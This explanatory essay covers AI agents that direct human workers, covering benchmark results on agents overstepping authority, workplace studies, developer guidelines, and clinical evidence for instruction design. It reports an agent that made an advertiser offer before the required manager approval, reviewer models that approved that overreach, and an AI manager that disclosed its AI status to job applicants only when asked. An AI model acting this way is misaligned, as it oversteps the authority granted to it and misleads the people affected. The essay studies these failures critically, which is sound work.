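Staff at the company's Stockholm café, which has an AI manager called Mona, had an easier mistake to catch. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona didn't know the kitchen as the staff did, so it should have asked them before ordering.

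### How often agents overstep

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of judgment in 100 simulated workdays. In each one, an AI agent holds a job in a small organization and receives work by email, chat and calendar. Other language models play its coworkers, who have their own roles, authority and goals. The tasks are technically simple, such as updating a schedule, but it is hard to know whose approval the agent needs, what it may reveal and whom it has to tell. The workdays have 566 checks in total, and the agent passes a workday only if it meets all of that day's checks.

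The table shows how often agents failed different kinds of checks. Some checks count in more than one row.

| What the check required | Failed, average of 11 models | Failed, three strongest setups |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task correctly and on time | 10.8% | 5.5% |
| Telling the right people at the right time | 18.3% | 8.9% |
| Making sure that statements and promises are true | 19.9% | 10.8% |
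| Leaving other people's decisions to them | 25.1% | 14.0% |
| Weighing hazards and uncertainty | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| Keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly | 38.7% | 25.9% |

The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning effort, passed 68 percent of workdays. At that rate, if each day brought a new task, it would finish about one in seven five-day weeks without a failure. The tasks are harder than average, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of four models had failed during development. But when human reviewers disagreed with the grading model, the grading model had been too lenient.

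In one task, the agent schedules programs for a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a show that an advertiser had paid for. The agent may not offer the advertiser another slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. In two of three runs, Astra 6.2 made the offer before the manager had agreed. In one of those runs, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but it had already told the advertiser when to tune in.

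Raising the models' reasoning effort reduced failures to do something required by 30 percent, but reduced failures to hold back by only 10 percent.

A second AI agent would probably not have caught the offer either. Barres and colleagues asked five models to read finished workdays, without the checks, and decide whether the agent had handled them well. Four of the five objected to fewer than 40 percent of the workdays that had failed. In 30 reviews of the two workdays in which Astra 6.2 made the unapproved offer, the models approved of its conduct every time.

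People find this difficult too. Professionals who took the agent's place did about as well as the average agent on discretion and fairness, and worse on everything else. They had to learn an unfamiliar company while the clock ran at eight times normal speed, so the comparison understates how well they could do in their own jobs.

The safest way for an organization to limit what agents can tell its staff to do is to build the limit into the software. If a physician must approve a dose change, the system should hold the agent's message to the nurse until the physician has approved it. Like the hard stop in the Philadelphia warfarin trial, this can delay treatment that a patient needs. But it doesn't depend on the agent recognizing that the decision belongs to someone else, which agents often fail to do.

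### Authority that an agent has to earn

Workers who have tried such agents want them to start with little authority. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. It worked in the teams' group chats and shared documents, where it could file bug reports, schedule meetings and suggest moving an argument elsewhere, sometimes unprompted. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. They found a sense that the agent should gradually earn the freedom to act on its own, and that it struggled with each team's unwritten rules.

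The company gave staff some control over the agent. It could join a team only if everyone on the team opted in, it could send private messages only to people who had agreed to them, and anyone could tag a message or document to stop the agent from reading it. But these controls limit what the agent can read and whom it can contact, and a nurse or shop assistant who takes orders from an agent can hardly opt out of receiving them.

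An agent has to earn authority separately for each kind of instruction. If it sends 300 correct shift changes in a row, a manager can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 100 is wrong. That record is almost no evidence that its drug doses are right, and one error in 100 would be far too many for a dangerous drug.

Wikipedia's editors went through a similar process with ClueBot, a program that judged their edits and sometimes overruled them. When they debated whether to approve it, the program caught about 70 percent of the edits identified as vandalism. The editors' objections, raised over weeks of public debate, led the developers to refine the bot's rules, limit its authority and create formal ways to challenge its judgments (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026). The editors had a say before the bot got the power to overrule them. Andon Market's staff had no such say because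 Luna was their manager from the start. Wikipedia could also tolerate more mistakes than a hospital can, because an editor can restore a deleted sentence in seconds.

### What the developers' rules leave open

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave. Both documents focus on whose instructions a model should follow and give much less guidance on how it should instruct people.

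In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says Claude should give weight to instructions from its "principals": Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude and the users who talk to it. Claude should be honest and considerate toward other people, such as the other party in a negotiation, and care about their wellbeing, but it doesn't represent their interests.

An employee whom Claude manages doesn't fit neatly into either group. A shop assistant who messages Luna for help looks like a user, but when Luna tells the assistant to stay in the store, Luna is acting for Andon Labs. If the assistant objects, Luna could treat the objection as a user's instruction or as information from an outsider, and the difference matters when the assistant is trying to stop a mistake.

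Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before a potentially destructive action, when pausing for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It also forbids Claude to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. That rule doesn't require an agent to disclose unprompted that it's an AI, and a nurse who receives an order from an agent may never think to ask. The Next Web reports that in job interviews, Luna sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked, on the grounds that disclosure would deter good candidates.

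In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, which it has since reorganized, OpenAI told its models to agree with the user on the scope of any work they do on their own, including acceptable side effects and when to pause for approval. It also told them to prefer reversible actions. These rules protect the user from surprises. But when an agent drafts an order for a physician, the physician is the user, and the nurse who has to carry out the order had no part in the agreement.

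Neither company can settle this alone, because a hospital decides who may give orders to whom. But a developer could set a few defaults for messages that tell people what to do, and a hospital or shop could add to them.

### What an instruction should contain

An instruction should include its source, who approved it, the facts behind it, the conditions under which the person should not follow it, and the name of someone to ask. It should also have an expiry time, and the sender needs a way to recall it. The evidence for most of these recommendations is indirect.

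The best evidence comes from research on how physicians hand over patients at the end of a shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a method called I-PASS at nine children's hospitals. The physician leaving states how ill the patient is, summarizes the case, lists what remains to be done and explains what to do if something goes wrong. The physician taking over then summarizes all this aloud. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell from 4.7 to 3.3. The handovers took no longer than before.

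The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so something else may have contributed to the result. The hospitals also trained and observed their staff, and the study can't show which part of the method was responsible. Still, it supports giving people the facts and the exceptions along with the task, and a written instruction can include both.

The last step of I-PASS resembles read-back, in which a person repeats a spoken order or result and the speaker confirms it. Barenfanger and colleagues studied 822 telephone calls in which laboratory staff reported results (*Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*, 2004). In 29 calls (3.5 percent), read-back exposed errors, which the callers corrected. However, read-back catches only what the listener misheard. If the nurse at UCSF had read back 38½ tablets, the system would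 have confirmed the number. An agent should ask a question that requires thought, such as what finding would lead the nurse to hold the order.

Naming the source matters because people often leave it out when they relay an instruction. No trial seems to have tested whether nurses catch more errors when an order identifies the parts that software wrote. Labeling those parts might make nurses resist good orders, as people in Toronto resisted the robot in charge. Some managers in the Boston Consulting Group experiment checked work less carefully when it came from an "AI employee", so the label should be plain, such as "dose estimated by software", and should not give the software a name or job title.

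The recipient should be able to check the facts. A nurse who reads "Kidney function: no result on file" can look for the missing result, whereas a fluent argument for the treatment may simply persuade her, as the AI's reasons did in the Russian experiment on moral dilemmas.

Outside the ward, including facts in an instruction can reveal private information. Barres and colleagues found that when agents failed to be discreet, they most often let a secret slip while refusing to reveal it. If Luna asks someone to cover a shift, it shouldn't explain that a colleague is in the hospital. An agent should therefore give the facts that bear on whether the instruction is right, and only to people entitled to them.

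The closest evidence on giving instructions an expiry time comes from urinary catheters, which cause more infections the longer they stay in. Meddings and colleagues (2010) pooled studies of systems that reminded staff to remove a catheter or automatically ended the order for it, and found that infections fell by about half. Expiry can also do harm, for instance if an antibiotic order lapses overnight because nobody renewed it. An instruction for a one-time task can lapse without a prompt, but the system should ask someone to renew a continuing treatment before it ends.

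### The fluid order, rewritten

In the Hart case, the charge nurse gave Hart an order. An agent could instead have sent him the following message directly, with a copy to her. The names and numbers are invented.

> Sepsis is possible but not confirmed. This is an automatic message under the hospital's sepsis protocol. No physician has reviewed it. It is based on a blood pressure of 82/50, reported by the ambulance crew at 2:05 p.m. The patient's medical history and kidney function are not available. Put the patient in a room, take vital signs and prepare to give fluids. Before starting fluids, check for dialysis, kidney failure or heart failure. If you find any of these, or have another concern, hold the fluids and call Dr. Novak at extension 4410. If there is no answer within two minutes, call intensive care at 4420. This instruction expires at 2:35 p.m. If no physician has written an order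 by 2:20, the system will page one.

The line about dialysis would have helped only if whoever wrote the message had thought of dialysis, and then they could also have put it in the protocol. The words "not available" are more useful because they also cover exceptions that nobody foresaw. They show the nurse that the software has no information about the patient's kidneys, so what he sees at the bedside should count for more than the alert.

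With this message, Hart also wouldn't have to defend withholding the fluids, as he did before, because he would be under instructions to hold them and call the physician. The physician might still decide to give them, since some dialysis patients with sepsis need fluid.

But the message takes about half a minute to read. A nurse who received 60 in a shift would spend half an hour reading them and would soon start to skim. A hospital should keep the full form for instructions that could seriously hurt someone and use a single line for the rest.

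It should also test the wording before using it on patients. In a simulation, some nurses could receive the old order and others the new one, for a mix of dialysis patients and patients who urgently need fluids. The new wording is worth adopting only if it prevents more harm to the dialysis patients than it causes by delaying fluids for the others.

### Keeping track and calling back

Luna's handbook disappeared because only Luna's memory linked the rule to the people it applied to. An agent's instructions need to be kept in a record outside the model, where staff can see which ones are in force, when each one started and what has replaced it. With such a record, ordinary software could have compared the shop's shift times with the handbook and reported the third late arrival within 30 days.

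Goryachev proposes a report that lists every policy an agent has not enforced over some period. That would catch a forgotten rule, but it would also list rules that nobody had broken. A better report would count the times the agent should have enforced a rule and didn't. If Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, that count would have been at least 11.

The same record makes a recall possible. Suppose an agent sends a wrong instruction to 40 nurses, and ten of them carry it out every 15 minutes. If the agent withdraws it after 30 minutes, 20 nurses have already acted. If 18 of the other 20 read the withdrawal in time, the wrong treatment still reaches 22 patients. If nurses have to acknowledge the withdrawal, the agent can see within minutes which two haven't and ask someone to phone them. The hospital also needs a list of the nurses who acted, because their patients have to be examined.

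An agent that recalls an instruction should identify which one it is cancelling and tell people what to do if they have already carried it out. "Disregard my last message" does neither, and someone who received three messages that morning may disregard the wrong one. At Andon Market, Luna approved the snacks and then withdrew its approval, and Barmann doesn't report whether the employee saw the second message before going to the store. If Luna had required an acknowledgment, the lab would have known whether the employee had defied the instruction or missed it.

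No study seems to have measured how reliably people stop following an instruction after an agent withdraws it. A hospital could test this in a drill by sending a harmless instruction to every ward, cancelling it ten minutes later and counting how many people carry it out anyway.
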